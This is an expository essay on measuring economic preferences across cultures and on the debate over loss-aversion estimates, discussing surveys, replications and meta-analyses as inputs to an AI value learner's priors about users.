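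The stakes have to be comparable across populations. A loss of $20 is minor for an office worker in Boston and serious for many people in Lagos, so asking both about $20 would confuse the effects of culture and wealth. Researchers can convert sums by purchasing power so that each buys the same goods, but those goods may still cost one person an hour's pay and another a day's. Falk and colleagues instead scaled the sums to each country's median household income and rounded them to keep the arithmetic easy. If people refuse bets because they fear being unable to pay the rent, income is the better basis for scaling. Neither method accounts for inequality within a country, where a stake set for the median household is trivial for some people and frightening for others.

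The questions must also keep their meaning in translation. Gallup's translators put each question into the local language and then back into the original, repeating this until the two versions agreed. The team also piloted the questions in 22 countries. A question about punishing others for unfair behaviour confused some respondents because it did not specify who had been treated unfairly, so the team split it into two questions, one about unfairness to oneself and one about unfairness to someone else. Back-translation would probably have missed this problem because it was already in the original question.

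Some problems remain even after a perfect translation. People answering the patience question are told to assume there is no inflation, because expecting inflation can make them look impatient. That assumption is much harder for someone who has watched prices double in a few years than for someone in Switzerland.

Samples must also match in traits such as age and education. Falk and colleagues drew representative samples, with a median of 1,000 people per country, but many cross-cultural studies recruit students. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other cannot refuse. *The weirdest people in the world?* reports that adults in Missouri gave away 47 per cent on average, while first-year students gave 32 per cent. Comparing those students with adults in another country could make a difference in age or education look like one in culture. In a summary of more than 7,000 studies,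 students and other adults differed in the direction or size of the effect for about half of the phenomena covered.

Testing students in every country keeps the samples similar but limits the conclusion to students. It may also hide differences between countries, because where few people go to university, students are less like their neighbours and may have more in common with students abroad.

#### Whether a task measures the same thing

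Measures with similar names can rank countries quite differently. Falk and colleagues compared their patience scores from the Global Preference Survey with a question from the World Values Survey, another large international poll, about whether children should learn thrift. Across 60 countries the correlation was only 0.09, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation with a better-known index of "long-term orientation", by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, was higher at 0.44, but that index ranks Eastern European and Asian countries as considerably more patient than the Global Preference Survey does. A designer who wanted a patience prior for Poland would get a different one from each source.

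Falk and colleagues have good grounds for preferring their own measure. They chose the questions that best predicted decisions about real money in tests. Patient people in their data are also more likely to save and to have more education, and this pattern is similar in almost all countries. However, they ran those tests in Germany, so they gave each question the weight that worked best for Germans. They also compared self-rated mathematical ability only within countries, because people in different countries might interpret the scale differently. Yet their measures of trust and negative reciprocity consist entirely of self-ratings, and they compared those across countries.

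Researchers often check for this problem with tests of measurement invariance, which examine whether the answers to several questions fit together in the same way in each group, and whether people with the same underlying trait give the same answers. *Methods in causal inference part 3 measurement error and external validity threats* argues that such tests cannot remove biases that arise from how a study is set up. In the phone scam example, if distrust made people in one country equally wary of every bet in a questionnaire, all their answers would shift together. The answers would still fit together as they do elsewhere, so people there would appear more loss-averse. Detecting the problem would take outside knowledge, such as interviews, or a version of the test in which participants hold the prize before they choose.

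### Many Labs 2

A large project, *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2018), seems to suggest that this care is unnecessary. It tried to replicate 28 published psychology findings, using methods that other researchers had reviewed in advance. The project drew on 125 samples with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories, and gave each test to about half of the samples. Of the 28 findings, 15 produced a statistically significant effect in the original direction.

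The team then examined how much each effect varied from sample to sample. The usual measure is τ (tau), the standard deviation of the true effect across samples once the noise from small samples is removed. If an effect averages 0.5 and τ is 0.1, about two thirds of samples have a true effect between 0.4 and 0.6. One effect had a τ above 0.2, and eight others had values near or slightly above 0.1, which *Many Labs 2* treats as slight variation. Differences between WEIRD and less WEIRD samples were also small. The results depended much more on which effect the researchers tested than on where they tested it.

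The result is a good reason not to explain every failed replication by local culture, but it is limited evidence of universality. An effect that does not exist anywhere cannot vary much from place to place, so the findings that failed to replicate lower the typical variation. Also, none of the 28 tests measured the loss-aversion coefficient λ or a discount rate, or used an ultimatum game.

Schimmelpfennig, White, Gervais and colleagues, including Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, have made a more basic objection. They found that the project's samples contained little cultural variety and that it had little statistical power to detect cultural differences, so it could easily have missed real ones. The project was not planned around the comparison between WEIRD and less WEIRD cultures, which was exploratory. The team also thinks that participants, especially in the less WEIRD countries, probably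 had more education, money, English and digital skills than most of their compatriots. People with more schooling tend to be culturally closer to Americans. Even so, other researchers cite the project as evidence about the role of culture.

More participants would not have fixed this, because a test across cultures depends more on the number of distinct cultures than on the number of people, and 15,305 people with similar educations may represent few cultures. Splitting the sample into two groups could also hide differences within them. If an effect were strong in one less WEIRD country and weak in another, their average could still be close to the Western one.

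The critics also reanalysed the data using other measures of culture. The estimated differences grew slightly, but not enough to change the conclusions much. So *Many Labs 2* is decent evidence against large differences among fairly educated participants in university studies. It leaves open whether the same is true of farmers in those countries, whom a value learner on a cheap phone might well serve.

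### Carrying an estimate to another population

Often no good data exist for the population a designer cares about, so the designer must either borrow an estimate from another population or guess. *A Causal Framework for Cross-Cultural Generalizability* (Deffner, Rohrer and McElreath, 2022) sets out a way to decide when borrowing is justified. Researchers first draw a diagram of what they think causes what, including how the populations differ and how people came to be in the sample. They then apply simple rules to the diagram to work out which conclusions the data can support and which analysis to use to reach them.

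Suppose that researchers in Boston find an average λ of 1.4 among people under 40 and 2.2 among older people. These numbers are invented. Only 30 per cent of their sample is under 40, so its overall average is 1.96. In Lagos, say, 75 per cent of adults are under 40. If age is the only relevant difference between the cities, the researchers can keep the Boston estimate for each age group and weight it by the ages found in Lagos:

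λ in Lagos = Σ (average λ at each age in Boston) × (share of Lagos adults of that age) = 1.4 × 0.75 + 2.2 × 0.25 = 1.6

If a user in Lagos refused, an assistant using the raw Boston average would conclude that the voucher was worth less than about $39 to that user. With the adjusted figure, the limit would be $32.

In the diagram, an arrow runs from city to age and another from age to λ. The calculation works only if no other path connects city to λ. If incomes in Lagos are less secure and insecurity makes people more careful about losses, there is a second path, and 1.6 is too low. The researchers could not detect this error from the Boston data. They would have to either measure income security in both cities, using a Boston sample that included people with insecure incomes, or collect some choices in Lagos.

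The right adjustment also depends on the question. Suppose someone measures λ in Lagos and gets 1.6, and the gap between 1.6 and 1.96 would disappear if the two samples had the same ages. A researcher who wants to know whether culture affects λ should hold age constant, but a designer who needs a prior for users in Lagos should not, because those users are younger.

The Global Preference Survey suggests which age patterns researchers might carry over from one country to another. People become less willing to take risks as they age both in OECD countries, which are mostly rich, and in non-member countries, so adjusting a borrowed risk estimate for age is at least plausible. Patience, however, peaks in middle age in OECD countries but declines steadily from youth elsewhere. Researchers who applied Germany's age pattern to a non-member country would expect patience to rise in early adulthood,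 when it actually falls.

Income differences can mislead in a similar way. 190researchblog, in *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, summarises another paper by the survey's team, which found that richer people within a country are often more willing to take risks, while people in richer countries are often less willing on average. An assistant that applied the pattern between countries to individuals would expect its wealthier users to be more cautious, which would be wrong in many countries.

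### How much people differ within a country

A designer also needs to know how much a person's country reveals about them. Falk and colleagues divided the total variation in each preference into differences between country averages and differences among people in the same country:

| Preference | Share of variation between countries |
|---|---|
| Patience | 13.5% |
| Altruism | 12.3% |
| Positive reciprocity | 12.0% |
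| Willingness to take risks | 9.0% |
| Trust | 8.2% |
| Negative reciprocity | 7.0% |

Most of the variation is therefore within countries. Some of it is noise, because people answer carelessly or would answer differently next week. Noise inflates the differences between individuals but largely averages out over a thousand people, so it makes the share of variation between countries look too small. If only half of the variation in patience scores reflects lasting differences between people, which Falk and colleagues consider typical for such questions, the share between countries would double to 27 per cent. They are confident that this share does not exceed 50 per cent for any of the six preferences.

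These shares can be used to set the width of an assistant's prior about a user. Before the assistant knows anything about her, its prior for her measured patience has a standard deviation of 1, the spread of the whole sample. Learning her country reduces this to √(1 − 0.135), or about 0.93. With the correction for noise, uncertainty about her real patience falls to about 85 per cent of what it was. Either way, she could still be very patient or very impatient, and a few of her own choices may be better evidence than her country.

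National averages can still be far apart. The United States, Canada and Australia together score 0.73 standard deviations above the world average for patience, and South American countries score 0.21 below it. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.93 on this scale, a random person from the first group would score higher than a random person from the second about three times in four. Predicting that the first person is more patient would therefore be wrong about one time in four, which is far too often for a rule that no data can override.

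The variance split counts against fixing one number for each country almost as strongly as against fixing one for humanity. Country averages still have some use, though. If a learner centres its prior on the world average, its errors about Americans will mostly lie in the same direction, so adding more American users will not cancel them out. The errors shrink only if the learner sees more choices from each user or moves the centre of the prior for the whole country.

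It is uncertain whether the same proportions apply to the four regularities. The survey's lotteries involve only gains, so they cannot measure λ. Its time choices are all between money today and money in 12 months, so they measure discounting but cannot separate present bias from steady impatience. It has no ultimatum game and does not ask people to choose between their own group and outsiders. Its nearest equivalent to rejecting an unfair offer is negative reciprocity, which has the smallest country share of all, but people only report that they would punish unfairness even if it left them worse off, and the survey does not test whether they would.

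## Whether loss aversion is a stable trait or a product of the test

The usual λ of about 2 comes from a theory of choice under risk and a small 1992 experiment. Researchers have since estimated λ hundreds of times, and their averages range from 1.07 to 1.96. They disagree about whether people refuse a bet because of a lasting attitude to losses or because of how the researchers present the bet.

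### From a gamble to a number

In prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, usually their current position. In the 1992 version of the theory, which Kwon and colleagues built into their robots, a gain of x counts as x^α and a loss of x as −λx^β, where λ measures loss aversion. The powers α and β are usually a little below 1, so each extra dollar counts for less than the one before. *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021) points out that λ can only be estimated from mixed gambles, which offer both a possible gain and a possible loss, because in a choice between two losses λ multiplies both sides and cancels out.

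To find a person's λ, a researcher looks for a bet that the person is equally willing to take or refuse. In the earlier example, that was an even chance of winning $40 or losing $20. The possible gain and loss carry equal weight for that person, so ½ × 40^α = ½ × λ × 20^β. If every dollar counts the same, α and β are both 1 and λ is 2, as before. If α and β are both 0.88, as in the 1992 study, λ is 2^0.88, or about 1.84.

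If the powers α and β differ, λ depends on the unit of money. With α at 0.8 and β at 0.9, her answer gives a λ of 1.29 in dollars, which makes her loss averse, and 0.81 in cents, which makes her loss tolerant. Setting α equal to β avoids this problem, but not all researchers do.

### Where 2.25 comes from

Brown and colleagues trace the standard loss-aversion estimate, λ = 2.25, to Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 study of 25 graduate students from elite universities on the American west coast. The students made hypothetical choices between lotteries in three sessions. Tversky and Kahneman reported the median λ but not the mean or how much the students differed. Economists have used 2.25 in simulations of financial markets ever since. *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models* (2026) still uses it as a benchmark and gives the sample size as 300 rather than 25. Under the paper's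 own criteria, a benchmark needs at least 100 participants, so the 1992 study should not qualify.

The claim that people are loss averse is older than the estimate of how loss averse they are. Collins, in *Kahneman and Tversky’s “debatable” loss aversion assumption*, quotes the psychologist Eldad Yechiam, who found that Kahneman and Tversky argued strongly for loss aversion in their original 1979 paper on prospect theory without reporting any experiments to support it, and treated it as an established result of earlier research. Yechiam also argued in 2019 that later writers had misrepresented some of the early studies as finding loss aversion when they had not.

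Once the 2.25 estimate became famous, it may have influenced which results researchers were willing to emphasise. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, found that some studies reported high rates of loss tolerance only in footnotes or without comment.

David Gal and Derek Rucker made a different criticism in 2018. Some of the best-known evidence for loss aversion is the endowment effect, in which people who have just received a mug ask more for it than others would pay. The standard explanation is that giving up the mug feels like a loss. Gal had doubted this since 2003, when he ran a version of the mug experiment as a graduate student, according to Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion* (2021). One alternative explanation is inertia. Someone who likes the mug and the money about equally has no reason to trade, so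 she keeps whichever she has.

Inertia could also explain why people refuse bets, because refusing usually means doing nothing. In *The case against loss aversion*, Collins (2019) writes that risky bets may be better evidence than experiments with mugs, but only for an effect that varies with circumstances, including how much money is at stake.

### Changing the list of bets

Walasek and Stewart (2014), in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, suspected that the choice of bets produced the result. They started from a brain-imaging study that had found a median λ of 1.93 using bets with gains of up to $40 but losses of only up to $20.

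According to the theory of decision by sampling, people judge an amount by its rank among other amounts they have in mind. If those are $5, $10, $20, $25 and $50, then $12 is larger than two of the five and has a value of 2/5. In the brain-imaging study, a $10 loss was about halfway up the range of losses, and a $20 gain about halfway up the range of gains. If people judged by rank, the two would feel equally large, and their λ would appear to be 2.

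Walasek and Stewart gave different groups bets from different ranges, all with even odds. The online participants made hypothetical choices. In the laboratory, the researchers picked one bet at random and, if the participant had accepted it, played it for a tenth of the stated amounts. The median λ in each group was:

| Largest gain and largest loss | First online experiment | Online repeat | Laboratory, real money |
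|---|---|---|---|
| $40 and $20 | 1.79 | 1.59 | 1.81 |
| $20 and $20 | 1.00 | 1.01 | not tested |
| $40 and $40 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| $20 and $40 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.93 |

With gains of up to $60 and losses of up to $20, λ rose to 2.28. When the ranges were swapped, λ was 1.01, although the theory predicted clear loss tolerance. Inertia alone can't explain the pattern, because the statistical model included a separate term for a general tendency to accept or refuse.

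Loss aversion in daily life would then need another source. Walasek and Stewart suggest that it comes from the amounts people are used to paying and receiving. Small payments out of a bank account are more common than small payments in, so a given sum ranks higher among the payments out than among the payments in.

André and De Langhe (2021) replied that these results are not evidence that loss aversion can disappear or reverse. They attribute the pattern to estimating each group's λ from a different set of bets. Suppose someone weighs gains and losses equally but values money by its square root, so each extra dollar matters less than the last. An extra dollar then counts for about 30 per cent less around a $26 gain than around a $13 loss. An analysis that assumes all dollars count the same would put this person's λ at about 1.4 in the group with the $40 gains and $20 losses, and at about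 1 if gains and losses had the same range.

When André and De Langhe compared only the bets that all the groups had seen, the pattern disappeared. In the online experiments, only nine of each group's 64 bets were shared, because $12, $16 and $20 were the only amounts in both ranges. A comparison of so few bets could easily miss a small effect. The objection still means that the figures in the table cannot be taken as four different attitudes to losses. It also applies to the 1.93 from the brain-imaging study, which used the same uneven ranges.

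### Small stakes

In *Moderating Loss Aversion* (2020), Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues defended loss aversion with data from 17,720 participants. Critics had complained that researchers relied on students, for whom even modest losses can be serious. The participants in this paper included 360 recent car buyers in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, four samples of American households and more than 3,000 millionaires.

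In one task, people could accept or refuse a coin toss that paid €6 on a win and cost between €2 and €7 on a loss. The researchers calculated λ by dividing 6 by the smallest loss that a person refused, so someone who risked €2 but not €3 had a λ of 2. They found loss aversion at every level of knowledge and experience. People who knew more about a product were less loss averse about it, and older people were more loss averse.

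Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, repeated the task with 400 people online and got a similar result. Only 23 per cent accepted an even bet for $6, and the average λ was 1.46. But they saw two problems with the list of bets. Most of the bets had a gain larger than the loss, so careless answers pushed λ up. In another of Mrkva and colleagues' tasks, with a $100 gain and losses from $10 to $100, answering at random would give an average λ of 3.47. The losses also rose steadily from one question to the next, which may have led people to look for the single best bet, as in a multiple-choice exam. Shuffling the questions lowered λ from 1.59 to 1.32.

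Zeif and Yechiam then balanced the list by centring the losses, which ranged from $4 to $8, on a gain of $6, and shuffled the bets. With this list, 51 per cent of people accepted the even bet, and the average loss-aversion coefficient, λ, was 0.92. In later studies, people became more cautious as the stakes rose, with 64 per cent accepting an even bet for $10, 50 per cent for $20, 35 per cent for $40 and 34 per cent for $100. For bets around $100, λ averaged about 1.5.

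The endowment effect persisted despite these changes. In a further study, people asked an average of $4.28 to sell a lottery ticket that they would pay only $2.47 to buy, although their average λ was 0.91. The endowment effect is therefore poor evidence for loss aversion in bets, as Gal and Rucker had argued.

When Zeif and Yechiam paid out real money on the $6 bets, 69 per cent of participants accepted the even bet and λ fell to 0.64. However, participants had first received $8, the most they could lose, so nobody could finish with less than they had when they arrived. The study therefore provides little evidence about how people respond to losing their own money.

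Bleichrodt and L’Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory’s loss aversion is robust to stake size*, objected that an even bet is not a clean test of λ because, in the 1992 theory, people may weigh the same chance differently for gains and losses. Suppose someone is indifferent to an even bet, but treats a 50 per cent chance of winning as 0.5 and a 50 per cent chance of losing as 0.4. Her choice looks neutral, but she is loss averse, because she would be indifferent only if losses counted 0.5/0.4, or 1.25, times as much as gains.

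Their own method cancels out these weights:

1. They find the loss that makes a bet with a €10 gain worth nothing to the participant.
2. They ask what certain gain is as good to her as an even chance of the €10 or nothing.
3. They ask what certain loss is as bad as an even chance of that first loss or nothing.

The two halves of the bet cancelled out in the first step, so the certain gain must be as good as the certain loss is bad. If she names a gain of €4 and a loss of €3, λ is roughly 4/3.

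Among 266 students in Rotterdam, λ was between 1.25 and 1.45, and only slightly lower for €10 bets than for bets 200 times as large. All the bets were hypothetical, and the questions were harder than simply accepting or refusing a bet. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon also acknowledge that most studies find similar average weights for a 50 per cent gain and a 50 per cent loss. If so, weighting may explain some individuals' choices, but probably not why Zeif and Yechiam's whole sample looked neutral. The two teams still disagree about small stakes, though neither found a λ close to 2.25.

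### Three averages

Meta-analyses also disagree about the average λ. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart put it at 1.31. They included only published mixed-gamble experiments whose raw data they could get, which left 19 estimates from 17 articles. They fitted one model, with the same exponent for gains and losses, to every dataset. Only six of the 19 estimates showed statistically significant loss aversion.

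For their meta-analysis, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) included any empirical paper that estimated λ. In the published version, they report 607 estimates from 150 articles, with a mean of 1.955 and a 95 per cent probability that the true value is between 1.820 and 2.102. Besides experiments, their evidence includes stock prices, television game shows and transport surveys.

In 2025 Yechiam and Zeif reanalysed Brown and colleagues' data in a "re-meta-analysis". *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) reports that λ was only 1.07, not significantly different from 1, for bets with equal-sized gains and losses in no particular order.

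| Meta-analysis | What it covers | Average λ |
|---|---|---|
| Walasek, Mullett and Stewart | Raw choices from 17 articles, all refitted with one model | 1.31 |
| Brown and colleagues | Reported estimates from 150 articles, each with its own model | 1.955 |
| Yechiam and Zeif | Brown and colleagues' data, for balanced bets in no set order | 1.07 |

Much of the gap probably comes from these rules. Brown and colleagues combined λs from different models, and as the example in dollars and cents showed, the choice of model can change λ a great deal. Their broad search also brought in many studies that used lists with larger gains than losses, the design that Zeif and Yechiam criticise. A few high values also pull up the mean, which was 1.97 in the 2021 version, compared with a median of 1.69. The mean λ can be above 1 even when people are not loss averse on balance, because someone with a λ of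 2 and someone with a λ of 0.5 have exactly opposite attitudes but average 1.25.

Publication bias may have raised all these figures. Walasek's team and Brown's team both found some signs that studies with higher estimates were more likely to be published.

Brown and colleagues' search does have the advantage of breadth. Few of the study features they recorded, such as the type of data and participants, made much difference to λ, and 94 per cent of the estimates were above 1. So many results are hard to dismiss as accidents. But if most of the studies used uneven lists, their estimates could all be too high for the same reason, and adding more such studies would not correct this.

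The λ estimate of 1.07 comes from the cleanest tests, but these use balanced bets in random order, which people seldom face outside laboratories. Someone deciding whether to insure a phone or change jobs faces uneven stakes, often large ones. If λ depends on the surrounding options, 1.07 applies to one kind of choice, and a value learner that observes other kinds would need a different figure.

The choice of meta-analysis can affect an AI model's decisions. Yechiam and Tarabeih gave two older language models, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, the abstract of one of the three meta-analyses and then offered them a series of bets. GPT-4o's λ was 1.09 with no abstract, 1.79 after the abstract by Brown and colleagues, and 1.04 after the one by Yechiam and Zeif. The researchers had told the models to use only the information provided, so some effect was to be expected. But in another experiment, the models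 copied an invented group of 43 people about as closely as an invented group of 10,583. An assistant that treated evidence this way would be a poor judge of which λ to assume about its user.

### The American public

Most of the evidence in this dispute comes from students and online volunteers. But Chapman and colleagues surveyed representative samples of American adults, a total of 3,000 people, and paid them according to their choices. One choice was whether to accept a bet with an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. The bet loses a dollar on average, so someone whose utility is linear in gains and in losses would accept it only if her λ were below 10/12, or 0.83.

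In the main survey of 1,000 members of the public, 60 per cent took the bet, compared with 28 per cent of 437 students at the University of Pittsburgh. The researchers also asked 87 experts, mostly economists, to predict the results. Their prediction for the students was almost exactly right, at 31 per cent, but they predicted 30 per cent for the public. Only one in ten of the experts said they would take the bet themselves.

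Only 39 per cent of the public, compared with 49 per cent of the students, preferred an even chance of $15 or nothing to a certain $5.90, although the gamble is worth $7.50 on average. The public was not simply keen on gambling, since it was more cautious than the students when a gamble carried no risk of loss, though much less cautious when it did.

#### Measuring each person's λ

A single bet cannot separate λ from the curvature of the value function, so Chapman and colleagues estimated both for each person. Their method works much like a value learner. It starts with a flat prior for λ between 0.1 and 4.5, updates it after each choice and then selects the most informative next question. This prior gives loss tolerance (λ below 1) a probability of only about 20 per cent. Yet after 20 questions, 57 per cent of the main sample had an estimated λ below 1. On a separate set of ten questions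 the figure was 47 per cent, partly because the prior has more influence when there are fewer answers. In a 2015 survey of 2,000 people, it was 55 per cent. The corresponding figures for students were 32, 22 and 16 per cent.

Many people had a loss-aversion coefficient far below 1. Almost 40 per cent of the main sample accepted at least one bet in which the loss was more than double the gain.

Earlier researchers may have missed this because they offered too few bets that lose money on average. One large study of the general population used 56 lotteries, none of which did. In the $100 task that Zeif and Yechiam criticised, no loss was larger than the gain. A person with a λ of 0.9 and a person with a λ of 0.3 would both accept every such bet, so researchers could not tell them apart.

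This may also explain why the survey's results differ from those of the meta-analysis with a mean near 2, although Colin Camerer co-wrote both. The meta-analysis averages published estimates, many of them from students or from lists with few bad bets. Across 11 earlier studies that reported results for individuals, 33 per cent of participants were loss tolerant, about the same share as among the Pittsburgh students who answered the 20 questions.

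#### Possible errors in the survey

Of the people who passed all three attention checks, 53 per cent were still loss tolerant, as were 58 per cent of those who took longer than average over the survey. Attention matters here because careless people might accept bad bets without noticing. When measured with traditional lists of bets, 54 or 42 per cent were loss tolerant, depending on the format.

Another worry is that Chapman and colleagues' participants, like those in Zeif and Yechiam's paid study, were betting with the researchers' money. They received $15 in survey points before the 20 questions, and any losses came out of that. Chapman and colleagues tested a model in which people treated every outcome as a gain from zero, so that losing $12 of the $15 counted as winning $3. It predicted 59 per cent of choices, compared with 74 per cent for the usual model. This result does not rule out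 that people mind losing a gift less than losing their own savings. But the students were also betting with money they had been given, and they mostly refused the $12 bet, so the gift alone cannot explain the difference between them and the public.

#### A trait, at least in part

The survey also has some of the best evidence that attitudes to losses last. Chapman and colleagues retested many of the 2015 participants about six months later. The correlation between their two λs was 0.38, similar to those for risk aversion (0.41) and discounting (0.45). Of the participants who were loss tolerant in the first test, 71 per cent were loss tolerant in the second, whereas guessing would have been right a little over half the time. The measure therefore captures something lasting but would misclassify many individuals.

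Loss aversion also predicts behaviour outside the survey. Loss-tolerant people had gambled more recently, in casinos and on scratch cards, and kept more of their financial assets in shares. They had also suffered more financial shocks, such as losing a job, and had less money saved. Risk aversion, which researchers measure far more often, predicted almost none of this.

Loss aversion can be a stable trait even if the test affects its measured size. If a list of large gains doubles everyone's measured λ, the same people will still be the most loss averse, but the average λ will reflect the list more than the people. A learner could use such data to rank its users, but it could not take a λ of 2, or any other value, from one test and apply it to choices of another kind.

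Scores on a short reasoning test, with puzzles about shapes and arithmetic, were the strongest predictor of λ. High scorers were more loss averse, even after adjusting for income and education. Among college-educated people under 35, 31 per cent were loss tolerant, about the same as among the students. A prior based on students would therefore fit some Americans quite well but be wrong about millions of others.

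### Ruin and complexity

If λ varies this much, it may reflect the situations people are in. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) shows that something like loss aversion can arise in an agent that has no special dislike of losses. The agent values every unit of money equally and plans perfectly, but the game ends for good if its money runs out.

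In one example, an agent chooses each turn between a certain gain of 1 unit and a gamble with a 65 per cent chance of winning 24 and a 35 per cent chance of losing 30. The gamble is worth 5.1 units on average. With fewer than 30 units, the agent still takes the certain gain, because one loss would end the game and any chance of future winnings. Someone who saw only its refusals could easily conclude that it was loss averse.

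Chen measures the asymmetry by dividing the long-run value the agent loses after a bad result by the value it gains after a good one. Far from ruin, this ratio settles at

λ̄ = (z^(−r) − 1) / (1 − z), where β[pz + (1 − p)z^(−r)] = 1.

Here p is the chance of winning, r is the size of the loss divided by the size of the gain, and β is now the weight the agent gives to the next turn compared with this one. The number z lies between 0 and 1 and is found from the second equation. In the example, β is 0.95, z is about 0.60 and λ̄ is 2.23, close to the well-known figure of 2.25. If the gain and the loss are the same size, r is 1 and the formula reduces to 1/z, which gives 2.14, so the unequal stakes are not the main reason λ̄ is high.

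The match with 2.25 is a coincidence of the chosen settings, and λ̄ does not play the same role as λ. The agent accepts the gamble every time when it is far from ruin, even though its ratio is above 2. Chen warns against treating the ratio as an estimate of the psychological λ and does not claim to explain human behaviour. Still, the agent's refusals close to ruin resemble those of the woman with $25 left until payday, whose circumstances could explain her refusals.

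The same agent takes big risks when its prospects are poor. If every option loses money on average, playing safe only delays ruin, so the agent gambles on a big win when ruin is close. This resembles the finding that loss-tolerant Americans had less money and had recently suffered more financial shocks. The resemblance may be superficial, since the survey bets were far too small to rescue anyone's finances. Chapman and colleagues cannot tell whether shocks make people loss tolerant or whether loss-tolerant people take more risks and so suffer more shocks.

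The economist Ryan Oprea has proposed that people behave as if they were loss averse because gambles are hard to evaluate. He described each lottery as a set of 100 boxes containing different sums, with one box to be chosen at random. He also offered a riskless version that paid the average of all the boxes. If half the boxes contain a gain of $30 and half a loss of $20, this version pays exactly $5, and people who understand it should value it at $5 however much they dislike losing. Participants undervalued these payments much as they undervalued the lotteries, so they appeared loss averse even when they could not lose.

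Uri Simonsohn, George Wu and colleagues reanalysed his data and objected that many participants had answered questions about the instructions incorrectly. They may have thought that the riskless version was a lottery too. Participants who had answered correctly valued the riskless version much closer to what it paid.

In the American survey, Chapman and colleagues found that people who did badly on reasoning tests were less loss averse than people who did well. This is another difficulty for Oprea's explanation, because if loss aversion were mainly a failure to work out what a bet is worth, the low scorers should be more loss averse. Complexity could still matter if it leads different people to make different mistakes. Even the high scorers chose the option with the higher average payoff only 66 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for the low scorers.

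## Loss aversion across countries

Brown and colleagues' average λ of 1.955 comes mostly from studies in Europe (42 per cent) and North America (30 per cent), according to the health economics blog Healthcare Economist (2024), so it is weak evidence about a user in Lagos or Managua. Several teams have each run one test in many countries, but some tests that people cite as evidence of loss aversion cannot measure λ.

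### The 1979 choices in 19 countries

In 2020 a team led by Kai Ruggeri of Columbia University published a replication of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 study, which introduced prospect theory. The team put 17 of the original choices to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. The money was hypothetical, as in 1979, and the team scaled the sums to typical household income in each country.

Most of the evidence comes from comparing pairs of choices. In one pair, people choose between a certain 3,000 and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, and most take the certain sum. They then choose between a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of 4,000. The second choice divides both chances by four, so someone who weighs outcomes by their probability alone should choose the same prize again. But many people switch to the 4,000, because they give certainty extra weight. Other pairs test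 whether preferences flip when gains become losses, whether people give tiny chances too much weight, and whether wording changes what people choose.

With all countries pooled, 94 per cent of the individual choices and 12 of the 13 comparisons replicated the 1979 results. In the comparison that failed, participants split almost evenly between two gambles, both when the outcomes were gains and when they were losses, so they had no preference to reverse. About three quarters of the effects were weaker than in the original, and their strength varied between countries more than chance would explain. Their direction varied much less, and 77 per cent of the comparisons replicated even in Chile and Bulgaria, the countries with the fewest successes.

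This is good evidence for several parts of prospect theory, but not for any particular λ. The Columbia Mailman School of Public Health press release, *Global Study Confirms Influential Theory Behind Loss Aversion*, defines loss aversion as a preference for small guaranteed outcomes over larger risky ones. That is risk aversion, which people can show even when no loss is possible. Each of the 17 choices involved either only gains or only losses, so none of them can measure λ. Two people who differed only in λ, with values of 0.5 and 2, would give identical answers. The only question that set a gain against a loss was the attention check, which participants passed by leaving it blank.

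One comparison does test an assumption behind loss aversion, that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. People imagine receiving 1,000 and choose between a certain further 500 and an even chance of a further 1,000. Then they imagine receiving 2,000 and choose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. The final sums are the same in both cases, yet people in all 19 countries choose differently, so they evidently do judge outcomes from a reference point. But this does not show that losses weigh more than gains, since someone who weighs them equally (a λ of 1) could make the same choices. Ruggeri's team acknowledge that their replication does not answer every criticism of loss aversion, but they think it supports some of the principles behind it.

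### One mixed gamble in 30 countries

Researchers need a mixed gamble to estimate λ. The experiment in *All over the map* (l'Haridon and Vieider, 2019) included one, and its participants were 2,939 students in 30 countries, on every inhabited continent. Each student spent about an hour on 28 gambles and was then paid the outcome of one randomly chosen decision. The researchers adjusted the sums for purchasing power, and expected earnings were equivalent to about €18 per student.

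Of the 28 gambles, 14 had only gains and 13 had only losses. For each of these, students chose between the gamble and a series of certain amounts, which showed how much the gamble was worth to them. From the answers the researchers estimated w⁺ and w⁻, the weights that students give to a chance of winning and a chance of losing. The last gamble was an even chance of a fixed gain, x, or a loss, y, that varied down a list. The largest loss that a student would risk then gives

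λ = (w⁺ × x) / (w⁻ × y)

if every euro counts the same. For example, a student who will risk at most €10 to win €20 has a λ of 2 if she gives the two halves of the gamble equal weight. If she treats the chance of winning as 0.55 and the chance of losing as 0.45, the same choice gives a λ of 2.44.

λ was 1.94 for the whole sample and above 1 in every country. The statistical model also implies that 94 per cent of the students had a λ between 1 and 5. That figure is less reliable, because the model assumes a particular shape for the distribution and uses only one mixed gamble per student. The disputes over lists of bets also showed that a single list can raise or lower everyone's estimated λ. Since students in every country saw the same gamble, such an error would distort the global level more than the differences between countries.

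Those differences are large. The table shows estimates for male students in eight of the 30 countries, taken from l'Haridon and Vieider's (2019) *Supplement to “All over the map”*. The second column of estimates comes from a model in which extra euros can count for more or less than earlier ones. The last column comes from putting the first set of estimates back into the formula.

| Country | λ if every euro counts the same | λ if values can curve | Gain needed to accept an even chance of losing €10 |
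|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1.47 | 1.11 | €16.50 |
| United States | 1.61 | 1.31 | €17.70 |
| China | 1.71 | 1.50 | €18.00 |
| Ethiopia | 2.46 | 2.23 | €19.60 |
| India | 2.52 | 1.92 | €22.80 |
| Nigeria | 2.75 | 2.81 | €22.10 |
| United Kingdom | 2.86 | 2.25 | €22.60 |
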